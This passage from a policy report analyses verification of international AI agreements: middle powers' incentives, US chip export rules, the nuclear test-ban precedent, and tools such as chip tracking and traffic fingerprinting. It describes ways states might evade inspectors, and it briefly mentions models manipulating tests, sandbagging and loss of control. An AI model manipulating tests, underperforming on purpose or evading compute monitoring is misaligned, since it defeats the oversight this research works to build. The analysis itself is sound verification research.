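| Australia | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | No |
| Germany | Yes | No |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes |
| India | No | Yes |
| Japan | No | Yes |
| South Korea | No | Yes |
| France | No | No |

Governments that did not sign may still be worried. Britain stayed off the September list, but its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly that Britain would take a lead on a global AI agreement, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). France issued its own *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms, but that the French group CeSIA thought it was too weak. Signing doesn't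 prove much either, since governments that promise to "explore" an institution have not promised to fund one or to let it inspect anything.

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed AI oversight body to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the IAEA's full inspections apply to states that have renounced nuclear weapons, while the recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open. An AI body with the same rules would inspect Norway thoroughly and the United States and China hardly at all.

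### Why a state that cannot win might want inspectors

In the earlier examples, undetected cheating did so much harm because the victim had held back while its rival went ahead. Most middle powers have no leading AI programme to hold back, so if a superpower cheated, they would lose only the benefits of the agreement and end up roughly where they would have been without it.

Suppose a middle power loses 10 if either superpower cheats, and each superpower independently has a 0.2 chance of cheating. The chance that at least one cheats is 0.36, so the middle power would lose 3.6 on average if inspectors never caught any cheating. It could sign without verification, much as British officials in the test-ban talks were ready to settle for weak controls. It would still prefer inspections, because they would prevent some of that loss and would take place mostly in other countries' data centres.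 Middle powers therefore have good reason to want verification, but less reason than a superpower to insist that it meet a high standard.

That changes if the agreement requires a sacrifice. Suppose a country received benefits of 50 but had to give up an AI industry worth 40. It would still gain 10 if everybody complied, but it would now lose 50 from a violation, and it would need a detection probability of about 0.47. France, which has Mistral, would probably be harder to satisfy than Kenya.

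A middle power's beliefs about AI affect what it would want inspectors to check. If it expects AI to bring economic growth, it mainly needs to know that the foreign models its hospitals and firms buy have passed their tests. If it expects AI to give one superpower a decisive advantage, it needs to know that neither is secretly close to getting one, because it could not catch up with the winner and an alliance might not protect it.

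### The chip rule of 16 November

A government might want verification but not ask for it, because it needs American chips. The US Commerce Department's rule of 16 November 2026 on data centres that serve Chinese companies shows how much control the US has over data centres in other countries. The rule also covers those that serve customers from other places under a US arms embargo.

Suppliers need a licence above a limit of 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s. That measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a cluster. Access through an intermediary counts too. Installed chips can need a new authorisation if the data centre starts using them for Chinese customers, according to National Law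 Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The rule makes suppliers check who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if the data centre will not provide this information, regulators presume that the supplier knows about a prohibited use. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

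All shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, except those for American companies that file reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that exports to the United Arab Emirates need a licence unless only preapproved companies are involved, and that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify for one of the rule's exemptions. Singapore, the Emirates and Israel had all signed the American supply-chain declaration, which the State Department announced the day before, but signing did not give them unrestricted access to chips.

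The rule is mostly a constraint on the countries that host data centres. They lose Chinese tenants, and a host that joined a coalition to pressure Washington would depend on an American official for its next shipment of chips. But the rule also gives them something to bargain with. Washington cannot see what happens inside a Malaysian data centre without help from its operator and, in practice, from Malaysia. Operators must now keep the kind of customer records an inspector would want. Separately, Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

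These records would serve an American purpose, however. The rule covers how much computing Chinese companies are renting, but not what American companies do in the same building. A verification scheme that Beijing could accept would have to record both.

Some governments also have a commercial reason to keep inspectors away. The United Arab Emirates is building a large data centre in Abu Dhabi for Stargate, an American-led project, and customers might prefer a country that admits no inspectors. *A Call for Control* nevertheless carries the Emirati foreign minister's name.

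### Counting chips from the supply chain

Middle powers know a lot about how many AI chips exist because their companies help make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Its engineers service those machines, so it has a good idea of where they are. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

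Inspectors could check these records against each other. An H100 has five working stacks of fast memory, so 10,000 hidden H100s would need 50,000 stacks. If memory makers had sold far more stacks than the declared chips could contain, inspectors would know that somebody had undeclared chips.

They could find a large discrepancy this way, but probably not a single cluster. With 20.2 million AI chips in the world, a 1 percent error in the records would be about 200,000 chips, 20 times the size of the cluster. China also makes some of its own chips, which would show up only partly in foreign suppliers' records. A UN institution would also have difficulty because Taiwan is not a UN member and Beijing would object to anything that treated it as one.

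Hosting data centres gives middle powers less influence. If about 90 percent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States and China, inspectors with access to every data centre elsewhere would see only a tenth of it. Either superpower would most likely run a secret project in the other nine-tenths.

Middle powers can also test models. Britain's AI Security Institute has already compared Chinese and American models on hacking tasks. Any government can download China's open models and test them without asking Beijing, but it needs the developer's cooperation to examine a closed American model properly. Independent tests would help a state judge what declared models can do, but would not reveal undeclared ones.

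### How Sweden helped monitor nuclear tests

The best precedent for a technical contribution by smaller states comes from the nuclear test ban. In April 1962, while the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing about inspections, Sweden and seven other countries outside the two alliances proposed an international commission of scientists at the Geneva disarmament talks. The commission would have collected readings from observatories around the world and assessed suspicious events, but the superpowers did not set it up.

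Sweden carried on with the science through its defence research institute, which ran a seismic observatory at Hagfors. Norway and the United States built NORSAR, a large array of instruments north of Oslo. In 1976 the Geneva conference took up a Swedish proposal for a Group of Scientific Experts, which Swedes chaired for the next two decades. The group's members came from both blocs and from neutral countries.

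Their work depended on having stations in many places. An earthquake or explosion sends out waves that travel at different speeds, and the gap between their arrivals at a station shows how far away the event was. Combining the distances from several stations gives its location. The mixture of waves often shows whether the event was an explosion, which pushes outwards in every direction, or an earthquake, which comes from rock slipping along a fault.

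The experts tested a worldwide exchange of data in 1984, mostly short summaries such as arrival times and wave strengths. In a second trial in 1991, they exchanged full recordings. A third trial, starting in 1995, became the basis for the monitoring network of the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. The treaty has not entered into force, but the network has detected all six of North Korea's announced tests.

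Much of this would be hard to repeat for AI. A Swedish seismometer could record a Soviet nuclear explosion without Soviet permission, but a training run produces no seismic signal for a foreign station to detect. The scientists also had 20 years to work on the problem, and the physics of earthquakes didn't change in that time.

Sweden was both neutral and technically capable, a combination few countries have today. Sweden itself joined NATO in 2024. Britain, Japan and South Korea have the engineers, but all three are American allies and signed the supply-chain declaration. Asked about the declaration, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings in AI. Beijing might reasonably doubt that inspectors from those countries would keep what they saw from Washington. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) gives a more hopeful account of South Korea, Singapore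 and India, describing them as swing states that hedge, align selectively and broker between rival systems of rules. Singapore looks the most plausible of the three because it joined both the American declaration and the call for an international institution.

### Betting on a patron

The most pessimistic account of the middle powers' position comes from Conjecture, a London AI company. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) assumes that AI will automate the main bottlenecks in AI research and that no agreement will stop this. The best AI then improves fastest, so the leader's advantage can only grow. The race ends with one superpower dominating the world, a war started by a superpower that is about to lose, or a loss of control that kills or permanently disempowers humanity.

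A middle power in this model can do little except ally itself with one superpower and hope, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". The strategy succeeds only if the superpower builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a major war, and then respects the sovereignty of an ally it no longer needs. Even if each of these had an 80 percent chance, given that the earlier ones had gone well, the chance of all four would be only about 41 percent.

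The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that a lead can only grow. Followers have so far caught up within months, and the rough estimates described earlier of how much AI speeds up AI research were below what sustained acceleration would require. If leads keep shrinking, a middle power could ally with the United States, use slightly older models and lose little. The paper accepts that outcomes are harder to predict if AI progress levels off first.

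Other writers see the alliance as an opportunity. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht suggests that middle powers build data centres quickly and offer the capacity to American companies in exchange for the same access to models that American customers get. He wants middle powers to sign contracts with the companies and avoid treaties with Washington, so that firms such as Nvidia and Anthropic would have a reason to object if the US government tried to cut off access. Forethought, a research group, expects superintelligence to make the United States overwhelmingly rich and powerful, and recommends that middle powers take advantage of its need for partners to beat China. Either plan would make a middle power less likely to demand inspections, because its income or influence would depend on American AI continuing to advance.

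### A coalition without the superpowers

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a sequel to Conjecture's model, proposes a treaty that middle powers could start on their own. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of AI services from them. If an outsider crossed agreed red lines in AI research, all members would respond together, first with tighter export controls and sanctions and eventually with complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence. A superpower could escape the penalties by accepting verification.

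For verification, the proposal borrows from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group. It has the strictest compute limit of the drafts compared earlier. Members would gather their chips into declared data centres, and monitoring would start at 16 H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI expects the United States and China to lead its agreement, though, and the governing council would start with only those two.

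The coalition treaty would take effect once its members had 20 percent of both world GDP and world population. The countries behind the September call, together with the rest of the EU, have about a quarter of world GDP but only about a tenth of the population. Adding India would take them past both thresholds, but India had not signed the call when it was published, though it did sign the American declaration.

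A coalition could help verification by raising the penalty for cheating. If the rival that stood to gain 100 faced a penalty of 100 instead of 10, the detection probability needed to deter it would fall from 0.91 to 0.5. But with the same penalty of 100, deterring a government that expected to gain 1,000 would again require a detection probability of 0.91. The proposal concedes that even complete isolation might not deter a superpower that thought total victory was close, which is why it calls for the coalition to form early.

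Washington would also try to break up such a coalition, probably by dealing with its members one at a time. It could offer one country chips and threaten another with tariffs. The proposal is designed to spread the harm from retaliation across all members, but each would still have to believe that the others would not give in. The supply-chain powers have the most leverage and perhaps the most to lose, and in Conjecture's own model, the superpowers replace them with domestic suppliers within a few years.

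Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest a milder version, in which middle powers would require pre-deployment tests and independent audits for access to their combined markets. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises their argument. Companies would have a commercial reason to comply, and no government would have to threaten a superpower with isolation. The requirement would apply only to models that companies want to sell, so it would not cover a secret military project.

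*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle powers build advanced AI together, with the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. This might reduce their dependence on American companies, but it would also create another large programme for inspectors to monitor, and its members could no longer claim to have no stake in the AI race.

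Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objects to waiting for a global agreement because negotiations take years and the companies can carry on in the meantime. He told cash.ch, in *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, that governments could already use European law and laws against computer intrusion to hold developers liable. Australia's taskforce on the Medicare breach will similarly examine whether anyone committed a crime.

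## Designing verification that both beliefs could accept

Two states that disagree about what AI is worth can still sign the same agreement, but they need a detection probability that is high enough for one and tolerable for the other. In the earlier example, a state that feared a decisive loss needed a probability of at least 0.95, while a state that saw AI as an industry could accept inspections only up to 0.5. Negotiators could narrow that gap by combining verification methods, slowing violations, reducing their rewards or making inspections less revealing.

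### Combining methods

Suppose satellites have a 0.5 chance of finding a hidden cluster, sales records have a 0.6 chance and whistleblowers have a 0.7 chance. If the three methods fail independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.06. Together they have a 0.94 chance of finding it, which is almost enough for the worried state. They might also burden the inspected state less than one very thorough method. If the earlier formula for this burden applied to each method separately, the total would be 48, compared with 157 for a single method with a 0.94 chance. But 48 is still far more than the value of an agreement worth 10.

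Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside AI chips, two kinds of external monitoring device, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Human sources would make the technical layers harder to evade. For example, a state could hide a data centre from satellites by building it under water, but few companies know how to do that, and their employees might reveal it.

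Some hiding places defeat several methods at once, though. A bunker on a military base, with its own generator and carefully vetted staff, would be hard for satellites to spot and unlikely to produce a whistleblower. If one hidden site in five could defeat all three methods, no combination of them would have more than a 0.8 probability of detecting a hidden site.

Using more methods also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each method had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one would be 14 percent. The state with a loss of 1,000 might then abandon the agreement over a mistake. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of responses to ambiguous evidence: a request for an explanation, then a focused investigation, more intrusive checks at the suspect site, a temporary pause of its chips and partial penalties. These steps could let a worried state react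 to a weak signal without ending the agreement.

### The least guarded route

Multiplying the chances of failure works only for methods that guard against the same route to cheating. Baker and colleagues list four things inspectors must establish: that declared computing happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden ones. A cheat needs to get past only one of these checks. If inspectors had a 0.94 chance of catching a violation of any of the first three conditions but only a 0.5 chance of finding a hidden data centre, a sensible cheat would build a hidden data centre, and the scheme as a whole would have a detection probability of 0.5.

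The eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared focus more on monitoring known facilities than on tracking new chips or finding hidden facilities. Yet the two researchers expect the search for hidden facilities to fail first as the computing needed for a violation shrinks, and adding cameras to declared data centres would not prevent that.

Baker and colleagues qualify their rule in two ways. A cheat might avoid the least guarded route if it is too expensive, as building a secret data centre could be. A cheat might also split a violation across several routes, keeping each part too small to detect. To guard against this, they propose a buffer, such as setting the threshold for each of two checks at half the overall limit. The same reasoning suggests a quarter for four routes, so if an agreement could tolerate a violation using 10,000 chips, each check would need to detect one using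 2,500.

### Making a violation take longer

If inspectors have a 10 percent chance of finding a violation each month, 73 percent of violations go undetected for three months, but only 8 percent go undetected for 24. Even inspectors with mediocre tools are therefore likely to catch a violation if the cheater needs long enough to achieve anything useful.

Limiting the chips a cheat can hide would slow it down. If inspectors tracked every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored building, a hidden cluster could contain only chips that went missing before tracking began. About 400 H100s would need two years to exceed a cap of 10²⁵ operations, while 10,000 would need a month. But 400 chips are much harder to find. If the monthly chance of detection were 2 percent instead of 10, inspectors would have only a 38 percent chance of finding them within the two years.

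States could also slow the misuse of declared chips by restricting the connections between them. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry text to and from users but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during a big training run. Inspectors could check this arrangement without seeing any code. Its weakness is that developers are learning to train models over slow links. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents at ordinary internet speeds.

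Better methods also shorten the time a violation takes. If the computing needed for a dangerous model falls by two-thirds a year, a violation that takes 24 months today would take eight months if it began in one year, and less than three if it began in two.

Some violations do not become easier to find with time. Suppose inspectors have a 20 percent chance each month of finding any given site in one half of all hidden sites, and no chance of finding any in the other half. The average chance of finding a site in the first month is 10 percent, but the second half would all still be hidden after 24 months. Inspectors would therefore need to vary their methods.

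### Leaving less to win

An agreement can also reduce L, the loss from undetected cheating, by setting its limits well below the level that worries people. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare forbid training above 10²⁷ operations but require a licence from 10²⁵. MIRI's draft has the same hundredfold gap, forbidding training above 10²⁴ and requiring monitoring from 10²².

Under the looser pair of limits, a training run on 10,000 hidden H100s would break the licensing rule years before it reached the forbidden level. Inspectors would have those years to find the chips, if danger does begin at 10²⁷ operations. The margin would shrink as better methods reduced the compute needed. If that requirement fell by two-thirds a year, a hundredfold margin would last a little over four years, so states would have to keep lowering the limits.

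A ban on training above a low threshold would hurt a state that sees AI as an industry. Licensing would hurt it less, since companies could still train above that threshold if they declared what they were doing. But the licensing authority would learn about their plans.

Wagman would base the margin on warning signs. Governments would agree in advance to slow or pause specified work if, for example, AI did a rapidly growing share of AI research, models became better at manipulating tests, or a developer's use of chips rose unusually fast. They would have to set numerical thresholds for these signs. One government might think the recent jump in the share of Anthropic's research led by Claude should obviously trigger a slowdown or pause, while another might consider it sound business practice. Warning signs from a secret project would also be hidden from other governments.

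Defences reduce the loss without the rival's consent. A state could repair flaws in its networks, isolate the systems that control its nuclear weapons and make its missiles harder to find. Baker and colleagues think defences will eventually be necessary, because no agreement can hold back a given capability indefinitely as chips and methods improve. In their view, verification could make sure governments have time to understand new capabilities, and use them for defence, before they spread.

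Preparing to catch up would also help. In the earlier example, the complying state needed six months to match its rival after discovering a year-old violation. If it kept enough chips and staff ready to catch up in two months, its loss would fall from 90 to 70, and the detection probability it needed would fall from 0.44 to 0.29. After 1963, the United States similarly stayed ready to resume atmospheric nuclear tests.

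A large reserve of idle chips could look like preparation for cheating, so inspectors would have to confirm that it stayed switched off, which is easier than checking what working chips are doing. But a reserve would not help much if AI were decisive, because the victim might have no chance to use it. The state with a loss of 1,000 would accept a detection probability of 0.5 only if margins and defences cut that loss to 100. Someone who expects superintelligence to produce unforeseeable weapons would doubt that any defence could do this.

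### Checks that reveal compliance but not designs

A state could more easily accept inspections if inspectors learned only whether it was complying. In the model, such inspections harm the state less, so it can tolerate a higher probability of detection.

Cryptographers can already do something like this with a zero-knowledge proof. A developer publishes a short fingerprint of its model, so it can't secretly substitute another one later. It then runs the model and produces a mathematical proof that the result came from the published one. Anyone can check the proof in seconds without seeing the model.

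Producing the proof takes much longer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving a single pass of text through a model with 13 billion parameters takes close to 15 minutes. Proving one step of light retraining takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving a month-long training run would take the same hardware about 83 years. Proof times may be falling quickly. The paper also lists one company's claim that it can prove the output of a larger model at 53 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) a second, but nobody has peer-reviewed that claim.

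A cheaper approach is to record fingerprints of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device for this:

- It sits on the cables between the data centre and the outside world and computes a fingerprint of each message. The owner keeps the messages and the inspectors receive only the fingerprints.
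- It splits the beam of light that carries the fingerprints, so the owner can see exactly what the inspectors are getting.
- It removes places where the owner could hide information, such as spare fields in a message's header and tiny variations in timing.
- Later, inspectors choose some fingerprints at random. The owner sends the matching messages to a secure facility, which reruns the work and reports only whether it matches the declaration.

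Inspectors would need to check only a small sample. If the owner had misreported one message in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there was. If it had misreported one in ten thousand, the chance would fall to 27 percent.

Cankaya and colleagues have published only a design, though they think a few engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. The device would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the building, but would not directly stop the work. The design also depends on someone watching the building for other cables, and it does nothing about undeclared sites.

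The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have tried another method, in which a protected area inside a chip runs a test without revealing the model to the tester or the test to the developer. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), they have used it only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Chips with such protected areas have a poor security record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 flaws found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this technology and related security features.

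The table draws on these sources and on Ansari's survey of 20 hardware-based methods.

| Check | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Site visits and chip counts | Declared chips are where they should be | Usable now |
| Power meters for whole data centres | Roughly how much computing takes place | Usable now |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Usable now, reliability unclear |
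| Timing signals to and from chips | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Fingerprints of network traffic | Traffic matches declared work | Design only |
| Protected areas inside chips | A particular model passed a test | Small pilots |
| Tamper-resistant counters inside chips | How many operations a chip has done | Up to 4 years of development, then about 4 more to spread |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A particular calculation took place | Research on small models |

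The methods that are ready tend to be either intrusive or imprecise. An inspector counting chips may see how a company has arranged them. A power meter reveals little confidential information, but it cannot distinguish AI training from weather forecasting. Ansari reports that software combining several such measurements has identified training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an owner trying to fool it.

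Ansari argues that equipment for verifying a treaty should be tamper-evident, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, rather than tamper-proof. A determined state can probably break into any device it owns, but doing so without leaving a trace would be harder. Inspectors would still have to visit regularly to look for traces, and other states would have to respond to any evidence of tampering.

Even careful audits might satisfy only countries that hold one of the two beliefs. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four levels of assurance. At the third, auditors have access to everything a company does over several years and can probably find large undisclosed training runs. But a very sceptical party would still not rely on their findings when the stakes were very high. The fourth level, meant for purposes such as an agreement between the United States and China, adds unannounced inspections, independent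 audit teams and the destruction of sample chips to look for tampering. This level is infeasible today but might become possible in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

All these methods mainly protect secrets at declared sites. To rule out a hidden cluster, inspectors might have to enter a military building that contains no AI chips but many other secrets. Tracking chips from the factory would reduce the need for such visits, and Scher and Thiergart consider it more reliable than searching for secret data centres.

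### Could joint tests change minds?

The two states' standards differ because their beliefs do, so shared evidence might bring the standards closer together. Scher and Thiergart suggest that countries could test each other's models to check, for example, that capabilities are advancing slowly. Both sides would need to know that they were testing the right model, that the tests leaked nothing and that the results were meaningful. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects would be a modest start.

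Joint tests could check particular steps in the argument that AI is decisive. Scientists from both countries might measure how much a model speeds up a research team, or whether it can break into a copy of a well-defended network. They could use older models, or open ones that anyone can download, so neither side would have to reveal its best models.

Suppose a violation causes a loss of 1,000 if AI is decisive and 20 if it is not. One state puts the chance that AI is decisive at 90 percent, and the other puts it at 10 percent. Both then see a test result that is nine times as likely under one view as under the other. The table shows the detection probability each state would need if the agreement is worth 10 and the chance of cheating is 0.2.

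| | State that began at 90 percent | State that began at 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| After alarming evidence | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| After reassuring evidence | 0.90 | none |

Reassuring evidence widens the gap between the two standards, because the relaxed state no longer needs inspectors while the worried state still thinks there is an even chance of losing 1,000. Alarming evidence makes the relaxed state nearly as strict as the worried one.

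But alarming evidence would also make cheating more attractive. If a joint test showed a state that AI was worth 100 to it, not 5, the state would comply only if the probability of detection was at least 0.91, up from 0.33. The American atomic bombing of Japan gave the Soviet Union evidence of this kind, and Stalin started his crash programme to build a bomb the same month.

The effect of testing a very powerful model would depend largely on whether its developers could control it. If it often disobeyed them, both governments would have a reason to hold back, but if it did whatever they asked, the results would encourage racing. Scientists could reduce this danger by testing for control and capability together, though the tests might still show that a model was both powerful and obedient.

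Governments might also withhold their best models or make them perform badly. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that finding how dangerous a system can be at most requires testing a version without its safeguards, which is probably the version a military would least want to share.

### Which combinations could satisfy both states

In the table below, the minimum is what the state with a loss of 1,000 needs and the maximum is what the inspected state can accept. The agreement is worth 10 to each state unless the table gives a different value.

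| Change | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Inspection reveals a quarter as much | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Undetected cheating does a quarter of the harm | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Both, and the agreement is worth 20 | 0.60 | 0.89 |

Privacy and safety margins would be just enough together, but neither would be enough alone. Doubling the agreement's value as well would leave some room for error. A strong shared fear of losing control of AI could have a similar effect by itself, since the agreement in that earlier example was worth 60.

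Inspectors would still have to reach the minimum detection probability on the least guarded route. With a 10 percent monthly chance of finding a hidden cluster, they would need 16 months to reach 0.8 and nine months to reach 0.6. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would take nine or ten months to perform 10²⁷ operations, so an agreement that treated this as the danger level would narrowly meet the lower standard. A year later, the same cluster might need only about three months to do equivalent damage. But if inspectors had tracked all new chips since the agreement began, the cluster would have to predate it, and they would have had about 15 months to look, giving them a 79 percent chance of finding it.

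The state that thinks AI is decisive would also need to be deterred. If the safety margin reduced its gain from cheating to 25, down from 100, a penalty of 10 would deter it at a detection probability of 0.71. At a probability of 0.61, roughly what inspectors could achieve in nine months, the penalty would have to rise to about 16.

These combinations depend on invented numbers, and nobody has measured how often real inspectors would find a hidden cluster. The more plausible ones combine a high danger level, a much lower licensing level, chip tracking and prepared defences. They would suit a state that considers a decisive advantage possible but thinks it could be delayed or blunted. With today's tools, none of them would be enough for a state that expects one small secret project to win everything.

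Governments could begin with an agreement that required little restraint, so that undetected cheating would do little harm, and tighten it as verification tools improved. The risk is that AI improves faster than the tools do. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may become less concentrated in roughly the time engineers need to build the missing tools, which would make chips harder to track. Registering chips now would therefore help both states, because inspectors may later have to search for every chip that leaves the factory unrecorded.
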